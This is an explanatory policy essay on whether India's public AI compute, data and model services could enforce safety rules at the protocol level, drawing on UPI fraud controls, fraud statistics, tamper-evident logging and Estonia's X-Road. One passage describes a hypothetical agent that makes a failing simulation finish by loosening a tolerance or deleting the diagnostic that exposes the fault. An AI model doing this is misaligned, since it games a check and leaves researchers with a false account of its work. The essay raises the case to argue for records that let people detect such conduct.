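# Building safety requirements into public AI infrastructure at the protocol level

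## Public AI infrastructure and the payment and identity systems it is compared with

Public AI infrastructure is computing power, datasets and AI models that a state provides or pays for and opens to outside users, mostly researchers, start-ups and public bodies. India, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all run such programmes. Users reach these resources through an access layer, which is a web portal, gateway or programming interface that passes their requests to the models and machines.

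Since users have to come through that layer, some officials and engineers want to put safety controls there. They propose protocol-level requirements, which are rules built into the shared technical standard so that a request that breaks one does not go through. Such a rule might require a record of who used which model, deny a dataset to anyone who cannot show that the people in it consented, or limit what an unidentified user can do. The Indian government calls the general idea the techno-legal approach. Its supporters there see a precedent in India's shared digital systems for identity, payments and financial records, which automatically check a fingerprint, a PIN or a permission nationwide without an official reviewing each case.

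### What states provide

India's cabinet approved its programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or just over US$1 billion). More than 40 per cent of that goes to subsidies for computing power, according to a think-tank analysis that Sahdev (2026) cites in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*.

Private companies bid to supply most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and the government subsidises the rent rather than owning them. The committee report *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) counted 38,231 GPUs on offer at the end of August 2025. Digital India, a government website, still gave the figure as more than 38,000 in November 2026. The target is 100,000, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer on the policy from the Press Information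 Bureau, the government's press office. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025) also lists 1,050 tensor processing units, chips that Google designs for the same work.

Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists the chips' locations as data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. Users apply for the chips through one website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal. The subsidised price is about ₹65 an hour, compared with global rates that Jain puts at more than ₹200.

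The number of chips is a poor guide to how much computing the public programme allocates. In August 2026, the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported a minister's reply to parliament that the Mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for them. A pool of 38,231 chips running continuously would produce that many hours in about ten days. The suppliers may also sell capacity to customers abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), which counts fourteen winning bidders (the minister's reply gave fifteen). The public portal is therefore one of several ways to get computing from the same industry, and a rule built into the portal governs only those who use it.

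They use the portal because it is cheap. Sahdev argues that computing power is the one ingredient of AI whose price falls without state help, so the Mission's subsidy mostly makes it affordable a few years sooner. He wants the money spent on Indian-language data instead. If he is right about prices, the portal will attract fewer users as market prices fall towards its own, and any safety rule attached to the subsidy will cover fewer of them.

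The government is also acquiring its own machines. The Guidelines committee described a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs, then under construction, for "sovereign and strategic applications". By August 2026 the government had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi.

Datasets are the fastest-growing part of the programme. AIKosh, the Mission's national repository, held 1,500 datasets and 217 models in August 2025. By 2 August 2026 it held 13,970 datasets and 329 models, according to *Accessing AI Data*, from the Delhi research institute IMPRI. Official counts for February 2026 differ, with the explainer giving more than 9,500 datasets and another Press Information Bureau document giving 7,541. IMPRI also lists 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads, or roughly four downloads per item. Access is permission-based,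 so contributors keep some control over how their datasets are used, which is a small example of a rule built into the access layer.

Users can download some of the available models and run them wherever they like. Others stay on servers, and apps call them over the internet. Bhashini, the national language-translation programme, works in this second way. Jain counts over 350 models there, for speech recognition, translation, text-to-speech and similar tasks in more than 17 Indian languages. The Mission also helps companies build large models and lets them keep the intellectual property. It has selected 20 proposals, and the first results include two models from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

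Other governments have organised public AI infrastructure differently. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies, and researchers apply through a common portal. The European Union's AI Factories are centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, with support staff and access for start-ups and small firms. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two university-hosted supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and the government has promised to expand the country's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

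### One request, layer by layer

The safety controls possible at each layer depend on what that layer's operator can see. Suppose a start-up's phone app answers farmers' spoken questions and sends each recording to a speech-recognition model on a public service like Bhashini.

The start-up has the most direct contact with the farmer. It has the recording, the phone number and perhaps a name and location, and it knows what the answer is for.

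When the app forwards the recording, it attaches a key that identifies the start-up's account. The operator of the access layer can therefore see which account made the request, when, for which model and how large it was. In an ordinary set-up, the encryption that protects the recording in transit ends at the gateway, so the operator can also read or copy the recording. The operator usually doesn't know who the farmer is, because its contract is with the start-up and it receives details about the start-up's customers only if the rules require the app to pass them on.

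The next layer is the software that runs the model. It needs the recording in a usable form to produce the text, but it doesn't need anyone's identity. An operator at this layer can store every input and output without knowing whose they are.

At the lowest level, the company that runs the data centre measures machine hours, memory, electricity and network traffic, mostly for billing and maintenance. Its administrators could in principle also inspect the contents of memory, unless special hardware prevents it.

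The portal's operator sees different information when users rent GPUs, which is where India's largest AI subsidy goes. The operator receives an application stating who wants the GPUs, for what project and for how many hours. After approval, the user typically logs in to the supplier's machine and loads a model and data they choose. The operator can see the application and the usage figures, but not the training data, the prompts or the finished model's behaviour. If a start-up later opens its model to the public, its customers' requests go to the start-up's own gateway without passing through any state system.

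A rule about people or quantities, such as who may have an account or how many hours they may use, can therefore work on both kinds of service. A rule about content needs either a hosted model or an extra arrangement among the portal, the supplier and the user that ordinary rental does not include.

### Aadhaar, UPI and Account Aggregator

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payment and data exchange that public bodies and firms build their own services on. The Press Information Bureau's explainer lists Aadhaar and UPI first among its examples. Account Aggregator is less well known but closer to the AI proposals because it handles data and consent.

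Aadhaar is India's biometric identity system. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a statutory body under the electronics ministry, assigns each enrolled resident a twelve-digit number and stores a photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans with it. To verify someone's identity, a bank or ration shop sends the authority that person's number with a fingerprint, another biometric or a one-time code. The authority checks these against its central database and answers yes or no. For some purposes, with the person's agreement, it also returns details such as name and address.

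The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by banks and regulated by the Reserve Bank of India, launched it in 2016 and runs the central switch. A customer picks a payee in an app, often one from a private company such as PhonePe or Google, and enters a PIN. The switch passes the instruction to the payer's bank, which checks the PIN and debits the payer's account, and then to the payee's bank, which credits the payee's account. In August 2025 the system handled about 20 billion payments. An app that does not follow the standard cannot send a payment, and people who cite UPI as a model for AI have this property in mind.

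Account Aggregator, which went live in 2021, shares a person's financial records between institutions. A loan applicant, for example, can have six months of bank statements sent to the lender without printing anything or giving away a password. The Reserve Bank of India licenses competing companies, called account aggregators, which ask the customer for consent, send that consent to the bank and pass the encrypted records to the lender. The rules forbid the aggregators to read or keep the records.

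Different kinds of organization control these systems. One is run by a state authority that holds a central database, another by a company that the banks own, and a third by licensed private firms that handle data they cannot read. The phrase "Do for AI what India did for payments" does not specify which of these a government would copy. The IndiaAI Compute Portal, a state-run service that provides access to privately owned machines, does not exactly match any of them. The requests also differ, since a UPI instruction has a payer, a payee and an amount that a computer can check, while a GPU job can be any program.

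### Where the proposal comes from, and how much of it exists

The main official source is the Guidelines. The electronics ministry appointed the drafting committee in July 2025 and released its text that November. In the chapter on infrastructure, the committee recommends better datasets, affordable computing power and the integration of AI with DPI. It expects this integration to bring privacy, transparency and security "by design". In the later chapter on risk mitigation, it describes the techno-legal approach of writing policy measures into technical standards and protocols, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

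Its examples are the authentication of AI-generated content, privacy-preserving tools for AI development, and transparency in automated decisions that affect people's lives or livelihoods. It also discusses DEPA, the consent-based design for data sharing behind Account Aggregator. None of these concerns who may rent a GPU or what they may run on it. The idea that the portal allocating public computing power should also enforce safety rules requires combining the two chapters, and the committee does not spell out that step in either.

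Another difficulty with the slogan is that architecture can enforce legal requirements only where they exist. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets requirements for consent, and organisations must comply with it in full by May 2027. No comparable statute limits who may access which AI capabilities, and the committee advised against a separate AI law for now. Somebody would still have to write the policy that an access gate enforces. The committee's test is that techno-legal measures suit cases with "a clear regulatory objective", and logging or gating would have to meet it too.

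The Guidelines print the slogan in quotation marks. Almost the same words, "architecture enforces what law requires", appear in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. iSPIRT is a volunteer think tank of Indian software people that helped to design the country's digital systems. It goes much further than the committee, proposing, for instance, that every inference (every run of a trained model) leave a trace in a log. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* dates the group's first sketch of DEPA to 2016 and presents DEPA as the last layer of the same family of systems as Aadhaar and UPI. Jain thanks colleagues from the EkStep Foundation, whose co-founder Nandan Nilekani was the first head of the Aadhaar authority. So the comparison with payments and identity comes partly from people who built those systems, and who know very well how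 they work at scale but are unlikely to be their harshest critics.

Jain's paper, dated 29 December 2025, is the first in a series of white papers from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior science official. It is mainly about access. Jain wants "DPI for AI" to be a set of modules, starting with light elements such as directories, metadata standards and access protocols. Consent-based data flows and a coordinated exchange for computing power would follow as institutions become able to run them. He is cautious about the idea and warns that a badly designed access layer could create new bottlenecks or shut out smaller institutions.

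The second white paper, on the techno-legal framework, followed in January 2026, as Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance* reported. According to the summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), an official register of company directors, it recommends using Aadhaar, UPI, DEPA and the document store DigiLocker to extend techno-legal compliance across many organisations, while acknowledging trade-offs such as that between privacy and model performance.

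*AI Regulation In India* (Bahukhandi, 2026), a lawyer's survey of the field, describes the Guidelines as non-binding but likely to shape later rules. The white papers carry a notice that they are not formal policy positions. Existing sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement, as the Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed the month after the release. The committee left open the possibility that some voluntary measures will become mandatory as the industry matures.

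India has built a subsidised computing service with a portal, a large catalogue of datasets and models, a set of hosted language models, and, separately, working systems for identity, payments and financial data. The integrated stack that would join them is only a recommendation. The national database of AI incidents and the common technical standards were also recommendations when the government published its explainer in February 2026.

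One techno-legal rule for AI does have the force of law. Bahukhandi notes that since 20 February 2026, online services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video have had to label the results and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used. The rule applies whether the services use public or private computing power.

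## What it means to build a requirement into the protocol

A protocol-level requirement blocks any request that violates it. The same rule could take other forms, as most rules do. Take the collect request, a UPI feature that let one person ask another for money. The second person paid by approving the request and entering a PIN. Swindlers exploited this, typically by posing as the buyer of something the victim was selling online, sending a collect request for the price, and telling the victim to enter the PIN to "receive" the money.

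Parliament could have made it a crime to send such requests to strangers. Fraudsters could still have sent them, and the police would have had to find the fraudsters afterwards. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, could have required payment apps, in its agreements with them, to keep fraudsters out. An app that ignored this requirement would have risked expulsion, but only once somebody noticed. A single app could also have removed the button, but that would have protected only its own customers.

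NPCI instead abolished the person-to-person collect request. Its circular, quoted in The Week's *NPCI to stop UPI P2P 'collect requests' from Oct 1* (2025), told banks and apps to make sure that after 1 October 2025 no such request "is initiated, routed, or processed on UPI". The three verbs cover the app that creates the request, the switch that carries it and the bank that acts on it, so a request would fail even if an app still offered the option.

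These forms overlap in practice. NPCI can issue such orders because it runs UPI with authorisation under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, as Outlook Money's *UPI transaction value reaches Rs 314 lakh crore in FY26* notes. A requirement is protocol-level because of how it takes effect when a request arrives, whatever the source of its authority.

### Lex informatica and "code is law"

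The idea that technical design can regulate behaviour as law does is older than India's payment system. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that the design of a computer network imposes rules on its users, just as legislation does. Even a default setting is a small local rule. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise these technical rules and use them deliberately.

Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous a year later in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, which, according to Katyal (2022), was based on Reidenberg's theory. Lessig listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way a place or system is built. On the internet, the architecture is software, hence the slogan "code is law".

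In Grimmelmann's (2005) account, Lessig argues that software can regulate what individuals do and that other institutions, including governments, can regulate software. Those institutions can therefore use software to shape what individuals do. On this reading, design decisions have the force of law, although they defy many common assumptions about law.

*India AI Governance Guidelines* uses a narrower and more comforting formula, "digital architecture enforces what law requires", in which the law comes first and engineers carry it out. The UPI PIN fits that description, since the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, requires two-factor authentication for digital payments and the PIN is one of the factors. The end of collect requests doesn't fit it well, because NPCI chose the rule itself and announced it in a circular dated 29 July 2025, nine weeks before it took effect. That is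 closer to what Reidenberg and Lessig described, a designer making a rule.

The Guidelines also use "techno-legal" for measures that are not protocol-level requirements, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, which they acknowledge malicious actors can bypass. A law may require services to add a watermark, but a video without one still plays because nothing in the system rejects unmarked files.

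### Some hard cases

Suppose a public AI gateway must log every request. Logging is a protocol-level requirement if the gateway withholds the model's answer until it has saved the log entry, even if nobody ever reads the log. But the protocol then enforces only the rule that every request leaves a record. It does not enforce a ban on forging bank letters, for example, because a forger's request still goes through once it is logged. The log may later serve as evidence for punishing the forger under an ordinary law.

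A filter that an administrator can switch off is a requirement for users, who cannot get past it, but only a policy for the administrator. The definition therefore needs to specify whom a requirement binds. This also applies to UPI. The payer's bank checks the PIN, but the bank's own systems could debit the account without one. The protocol does not prevent this, although law, audits and the wish to keep its customers restrain the bank.

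A third case is a form that rejects any application for GPU time if the "purpose" box is empty. The system makes applicants fill in the box, but it cannot tell whether an answer such as "medical research" is true, so it also accepts false answers.

Users can waive some rules. In its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), India's central bank, RBI, suggested a one-hour delay on transfers above ₹10,000 to other people's accounts, during which the payer could cancel. Because the payer could also exempt a particular payment or payee, the delay is a default of the kind Reidenberg had in mind, which is weaker than a requirement. RBI itself notes that a fraudster who can talk a victim into paying can probably talk the victim into waiving the delay.

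### One payment through UPI

Suppose a tenant sends ₹12,000 to her landlord. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), a reply to parliament, lists the main controls her payment must pass.

The earliest check ran before she ever paid anybody. When she set up the app, it sent a text message from her SIM card to tie her phone number to that handset, a step called device binding. The app can find her account because her bank has the same number on file. A thief who learns her PIN but has only his own phone cannot use the PIN, because his phone isn't linked to her account.

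She now enters the landlord's UPI address, the amount and her PIN. The PIN is encrypted in transit, and her bank checks it, not the app. Someone who picks up her unlocked phone can reach this screen but can't make the payment without the PIN.

Besides checking the PIN, her bank confirms that the account is active and has enough money, and that the payment would not take her over the daily limit. Some kinds of payment have their own limits. A limit caps what a thief can take in a day, though it does not help detect him. If every check succeeds, the landlord usually has his money within seconds.

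NPCI also supplies all the banks with fraud-monitoring models that raise alerts and decline payments. Unlike the other controls, such as a PIN that is either right or wrong, these models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a payment fails. A low threshold will block some legitimate payments, such as rent.

Suppose the "landlord" is an impostor who rang that morning to say his account details had changed. The phone is hers, the PIN is correct, she has enough money and the amount is under the limit, so the payment passes every rule and goes to a criminal. The controls established only that she wanted to send ₹12,000 to that account.

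According to RBI, account takeovers in India have become negligible, and most frauds are now "authorised push payments", in which a deceived customer makes the payment. RBI credits the safeguards that banks introduced under its guidance. It is judging its own work and gives no figures for account takeovers, but the claim is believable given how the controls operate. Meanwhile, complaints of digital payment fraud to the national cybercrime portal rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the sums involved rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. The controls may have worked as designed throughout, but criminals turned to deceiving customers, which the controls do not detect.

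### What happened after collect requests ended

The end of person-to-person collect requests looks like a good test of what a central rule change can do, because it had a clear date, applied to everyone, and had the stated purpose of reducing fraud. People had long complained about the feature. Eastern Mirror's *NPCI bans P2P collect requests in UPI from October 1* reports that NPCI had earlier capped such requests at ₹2,000 and that such fraud had "come down dramatically" as a result, but it gives no numbers.

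The government publishes UPI fraud figures by financial year, which runs from April to March. The figures for the first four years below come from the Ministry of Finance reply. The figure for the last year covers the period up to 15 March 2026 and comes from Kashmir Life's *UPI Frauds Spike to Rs 3867 Crore* (2026), which reports on a later reply. Total payments come from Prokerala's *Nearly 55.5 crore users onboarded on UPI by June* (2026). The rate is the fraud figure divided by total payments.

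| Financial year | UPI payments (billion) | Reported frauds | Amount (₹ billion) | Frauds per million payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 46.0 | 407,000 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 2022–23 | 83.7 | 725,000 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 131.1 | 1,342,000 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 2024–25 | 185.9 | 1,264,000 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| 2025–26 (frauds to 15 March) | 241.6 | 1,629,000 | 12.3 | about 7 |

The rate fell sharply in 2024–25, before NPCI ended collect requests, and hardly moved in the year of the change. That is not much help, because half of 2025–26 came before the change and half after it. Monthly figures would be better, and RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026) has them, but for all domestic digital payments together. UPI accounted for 85.5 per cent of payments by number in the second half of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *UPI Commands Largest Share Of Transaction Volume At 85.5%* (2026),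 so the monthly series is a rough stand-in. Added up by quarter, it looks like this:

| Quarter | Reported frauds | Amount (₹ billion) | One fraud in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 554,000 | 9.4 | 119,000 payments |
| July–September 2025 | 830,000 | 12.8 | 86,000 payments |
| October–December 2025 | 777,000 | 11.7 | 97,000 payments |
| January–March 2026 | 777,000 | 11.0 | 99,000 payments |
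| April–June 2026 | 901,000 | 12.8 | 89,000 payments |

The quarter after the change had 6 per cent fewer cases than the quarter before it, but 40 per cent more than the quarter before that, so supporters and critics of the rule could each choose a comparison that suits them. Comparing the same months a year apart reduces seasonal effects. From October 2025 to July 2026, there were 31 per cent more reported frauds than in the same months a year earlier, and the amount lost was 15 per cent higher, but people were also making many more payments.

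The quarter before the change was unusual. Outlook Business' *Rate Of Digital Frauds Rising Since July* reported that T. Rabi Sankar, a deputy governor of RBI, said the rate of fraud had been falling until about July and then rose. RBI was still looking for the reason, and he thought it could be cyclical or seasonal. If the summer rise was temporary, some of the autumn fall would have happened without the change.

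Other measures were changing at the same time. In May 2025 the telecoms department launched a Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which flags phone numbers with suspected links to fraud so that banks can block or question payments. Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026) reports the department's estimate that the indicator had prevented ₹6.6 billion of losses after six months and more than ₹50 billion after fifteen. Nobody can check how many of the blocked payments were frauds. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the indicator stopped about as much money between late 2025 and August 2026 as all the successful frauds in RBI's series took in a similar period. Any effect of the collect rule would then be very hard to detect.

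The effect on the amount of money lost was probably small in any case. RBI says payments above ₹10,000 make up about 98.5 per cent of the value of fraud reported to the cybercrime portal, and a person-to-person collect request could not exceed ₹2,000. Even if every smaller fraud on the portal had been a collect fraud, ending them all would have cut the total loss by only about 1.5 per cent. The possible effect on the number of cases is larger, since payments of ₹10,000 or less make up more than half of them. The official figures do not show how many of those began with a collect request.

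The definition of a fraud can also change. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) includes a separate series, which banks report to RBI under different rules. It falls 96 per cent, from 144,855 digital payment frauds in 2024–25 to 5,997 in 2025–26, the year that collect requests ended. A footnote attributes the fall to a rule that, since July 2024, has required banks to include only cases they conclude were frauds on the bank itself, which leaves out most deceived customers.

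If UPI no longer carries a type of message, nobody can use that message to steal. But the rule may not have reduced the number of people who lost money, because a swindler can ask the victim to send the money instead. To find out, NPCI would have needed to count collect frauds separately, or to introduce the rule at some banks before others and compare them. It used the protocol to change the rule for everyone on one day, which is the main appeal of this approach but left no group for comparison.

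### Six premises, tested on payments

People who hold up UPI as a model for AI seldom spell the argument out. To get from "UPI enforces rules automatically" to "public AI infrastructure can enforce safety automatically", they need something like the following:

1. Most use passes through the shared layer.
2. Harmful use is recognisable from what that layer sees.
3. The rule can be written as a check that a machine can run.
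4. The operator can refuse a request, or revoke access or a completed action.
5. The rule can be changed when it proves wrong.
6. The operator can be trusted with the power.

Payments ought to be the easy case, and the premises do not all hold even there.

UPI carries most digital payments in India by number. Its share by value was only about a tenth in 2025–26, based on RBI's totals, because companies and banks send large sums through RTGS, a separate settlement system. Cash payments use neither system. But for the everyday payments that most small frauds target, UPI's coverage is about as good as a regulator could hope for, even though a few private apps generate most of the traffic.

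UPI is worst at recognising harm. The switch receives data on who is paying whom, how much and when, but a gift to a nephew and a payment to someone pretending to be the nephew can look identical in that data. Patterns across many payments reveal more, such as when an account suddenly receives money from dozens of strangers and empties within minutes. RBI has built a tool, MuleHunter, to find such "mule" accounts, and is working on a platform that would give the payer's bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment.

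However, even accurate scores can flag far more honest payments than fraudulent ones, because fraud is rare. In July 2026 there were about 27 billion digital payments and 343,000 reported frauds. A detector that caught every one of those frauds and wrongly flagged just one honest payment in a thousand would flag about 27 million honest payments that month, or 79 for every fraud. Banks can tolerate that if a flag only puts a warning on the screen, but not if it means refusing the payment.

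A requirement can be built into the protocol only if it can be written as a rule that a machine can apply. A rule to reject person-to-person collect requests takes a line or two, but a machine can't be given a rule to reject payments by people who have been deceived, so RBI proposes substitutes. One is the one-hour delay on payments above ₹10,000. Another would require people over 70 or with disabilities to have a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000, unless they opt out. A third would limit the money an account can receive in a year, perhaps to ₹2.5 million, until the bank has reviewed the account. A computer can apply all of these, but none of them tests for deception, and each would inconvenience many honest people to slow down a few criminals. RBI acknowledges that a delay may conflict with the immediacy that digital payments were designed for.

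UPI is much better at refusing a payment than at reversing one. Customers recovered only 6.66 per cent of the ₹35.9 billion involved in reported digital payment frauds between the 2021–22 financial year and September 2025, according to Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026). Card networks and merchants have procedures for disputed payments, but RBI says that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. By the time the victim calls the bank, the money has often passed through several mule accounts. This is the best argument for checking payments before they go through, and it is why other countries have started to slow payments down. British banks may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours, and banks in Singapore impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after some risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device.

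UPI also shows that an operator can change a rule quickly. NPCI capped collect requests, later decided that a cap was not enough, and gave the whole industry nine weeks to remove them. Business Today's *NPCI to tighten UPI rules* (2025) reported the order on 13 August, about two weeks into that period. But the premise is about changing a rule *when it proves wrong*, which requires someone to find out that it is wrong. NPCI could not have learned from the fraud figures whether its change had worked or been a waste of effort.

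NPCI is fairly well placed to be trusted. RBI regulates it, and the banks that own it lose business when legitimate payments fail, so they have reason to complain about a bad rule. But RBI's monthly series counts successful frauds and leaves out both attempted frauds and legitimate payments that a bank or a model refused. Outsiders can therefore watch for rules that are too weak but have little way of spotting rules that are too strict. Wrongful refusal has been much more serious with Aadhaar, where a failed fingerprint scan can stop a family from getting its food ration.

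UPI comes close to satisfying the premises about coverage, refusal and change. It satisfies the premise about machine-readable rules when a rule concerns the form of a payment, but not when it concerns why someone is paying. It offers reasonable grounds for trust, though the evidence has a gap. It mostly fails to recognise harm, and the remaining fraud is concentrated in the cases it misses.

### Fixed messages and open-ended requests

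A UPI instruction is a short form that holds little more than the payer, payee, amount, time, a few reference numbers and perhaps a brief note. The designers decided in advance what could go in each field, so a computer can check each one against a rule. It can compare the amount with the limit, the PIN with the bank's record, and the message type with the list of allowed types. Two banks that apply the same rule to the same instruction should get the same answer.

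A request to an AI model also has a few fields of this sort, such as the account that sent it, the model it is for and the size of the request. Rules about these fields can work much as they do in UPI. For example, limiting an unverified account to 10,000 requests a day is equivalent to a daily transaction limit.

The rest of the request is free-form, with no list of allowed values. It might be one line of Tamil, a photograph or a hundred pages of computer code. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a bank's password-reset page may work for the bank or may be planning to rob it, and could use the same words either way. A user can also split a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. How well software can recognise harmful requests despite these problems is an empirical question, but it has to judge meaning, as in fraud scoring, rather than look up a value.

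Jobs on rented GPUs are even harder to check, because the user's "request" is a program. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. Inspectors can still catch particular programs they know about, or run a program and watch it, but they can't have a universal check for whether a job trains a dangerous model that works like a PIN check.

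The two systems also protect different people. Device binding and the PIN protect the account holder from everyone else, so she cooperates by keeping her PIN secret and complaining when money disappears. A safety rule on a model often has to protect other people from the account holder, who has good reason to make a harmful request sound innocent. The person he harms may never learn that a model was involved. UPI has faced only a mild version of this problem, in mule accounts whose owners knowingly take part in the fraud. In those cases, banks have had to look beyond the single payment to the account's history.

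## Logging who used what

Banks need records of an account's past activity to catch mule accounts. Logging, which would keep similar records for public AI infrastructure, is the easiest to build of the three main controls proposed. It doesn't require operators to refuse anyone, and they already keep records to send bills, fix faults and investigate abuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined how companies that rent out computing power could help regulators, and rated record keeping "highly feasible" with those companies' existing tools.

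"Logging" can mean metering how much people used, recording who they were, keeping what they typed and received, or tracing what an AI agent did for them. A ministry that promises to log AI use might mean a monthly total or a full transcript. A transcript is far more useful to the police than a total, but it also puts privacy at far greater risk.

### One investigation, four kinds of record

Suppose several thousand people receive forged bank letters, and the police suspect that someone wrote them with a language model on a public gateway.

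The meter records how much each account uses, in GPU-hours or in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It might show that one account made 6,000 requests of nearly equal length the night before the letters went out. That is a lead, but a school writing end-of-term reports could produce the same pattern.

Identity records link the account to a person or company through a company registration, a phone number, a payment card or the internet addresses used to log in. In this case they lead to a start-up whose app sent the requests. If the forger was one of the app's customers, they can be traced only if the start-up kept its own records.

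Content records hold the prompts and the model's answers. They could prove that the account produced the letters, but they would also contain everything the start-up's honest customers typed that night.

Records of actions matter when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. They could show that the agent logged in to a mail service at 2.14 a.m. and sent letters, and whose password it used. The conversation text might not include any of this.

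DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a case closer to what public computing is for. A research group asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent can get it to finish by loosening a tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that reveals the fault. The meter would show an ordinary job, and the result would look like a success. Somebody would need a record of what the agent changed to find out what went wrong.

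The table lists the fields an investigator would want. The judgements about names, hardware hours, power and network traffic come from Heim and colleagues, who compared what providers collect and how easily customers can falsify it.

| Field | What it helps an investigator establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time and serial number | The order of events, and whether a record is missing | The operator sets the clock and the numbering |
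| Account and access key | Which customer to question | Someone may have stolen or borrowed the key |
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who is behind the account | Customers can fake much of this |
| Hardware and hours, or tokens | How much computing the account could have done | Very hard for a customer to alter, but silent on purpose |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Customers can disguise a job if they accept a slower one |
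| Model and version | Which model to test again | Useless if the operator has since deleted that version |
| Prompt and output | What the user asked for and received | Exposes every honest user as well |
| Tools used, instructions sent, results | What an agent did outside the model | Misses any tool that bypasses the logger |
| Rule applied and decision | Whether a control let the request through | Shows nothing about requests that went elsewhere |

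Customers would have the most trouble falsifying how much they used, but their identity is among the easiest facts to falsify. On rented GPUs, a log kept by the portal also couldn't include prompts or outputs, because the portal never sees them.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

A log is weak evidence if the operator, or an intruder with the operator's password, can edit it unnoticed. The usual remedy uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string with a good function such as SHA-256.

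A hash chain applies the function to each new record together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

A toy hash chain shows what happens when someone alters a record. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new record's GPU-hours and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 500. After the fourth record, an employee changes the second from 45 hours to 15 to hide a friend's usage.

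| Record | True hours | True hash | Hours after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 620 | 120 | 620 |
| 2 | 45 | 265 | 15 | 235 |
| 3 | 300 | 515 | 300 | 585 |
| 4 | 80 | 045 | 80 | 215 |

If the employee changes only the hours, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 235 where the log has 265 and knows that something is wrong at record 2. A more careful employee would also replace all the later hashes, which would make the log consistent again. But the log would then end in 215, and anyone who had written down 045 beforehand would notice.

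Someone outside the operator's control has to keep a copy of a recent hash. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing a hash every week in the *New York Times* classifieds, so it could not later change one without altering thousands of newspapers. A public AI gateway could send its latest hash to an auditor every hour.

(The toy function is too simple for real use. By also changing record 3 from 300 to 230, the employee could get back to 515, and every later hash would match. SHA-256 allows no known trick of that sort.)

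Even with a good hash function, the operator can rewrite anything recorded since it last sent out a hash. The chain also can't detect a record that was false when it was logged, or reveal a request that the operator never logged. Signed receipts help with missing records, because a customer with a receipt for request 5,012 can show that the log skipped it.

The gateway can also store a hash of each answer instead of its text. Police who hold a forged letter can then hash it and look for a match without reading anybody else's work, but they won't find one if the forger changed even a single word before sending the letter.

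### X-Road in Estonia

Estonia's X-Road has connected the databases of ministries, hospitals, banks and other organisations since 2001, and it builds logging into the data exchange. Each organisation runs its own gateway, called a security server, and these servers send data directly to each other rather than through a central hub.

When a clinic needs a patient's address from the population register, the clinic's server signs the request with the clinic's cryptographic key and sends it over an encrypted connection. The register's server checks the signature and whether the clinic is allowed to use that service. If so, it passes the request to the register, then signs the reply and returns it. Both servers save the signed messages.

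The servers also get timestamps from an approved outside service. To avoid requesting a timestamp for each message, a server normally combines the hashes of a batch of messages into a single hash, and the service signs that hash together with the time. The signature proves that every message in the batch existed by that time. Later the server moves the messages into archive files and links each file to the previous one by a hash, as in the toy example.

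Neither side can convincingly deny or rewrite the exchange afterwards, because the other side has a signed copy and a third party has vouched for the time. The log is a protocol-level requirement, since a server that goes without timestamps for longer than a set period (some hours in the standard settings) stops handling messages.

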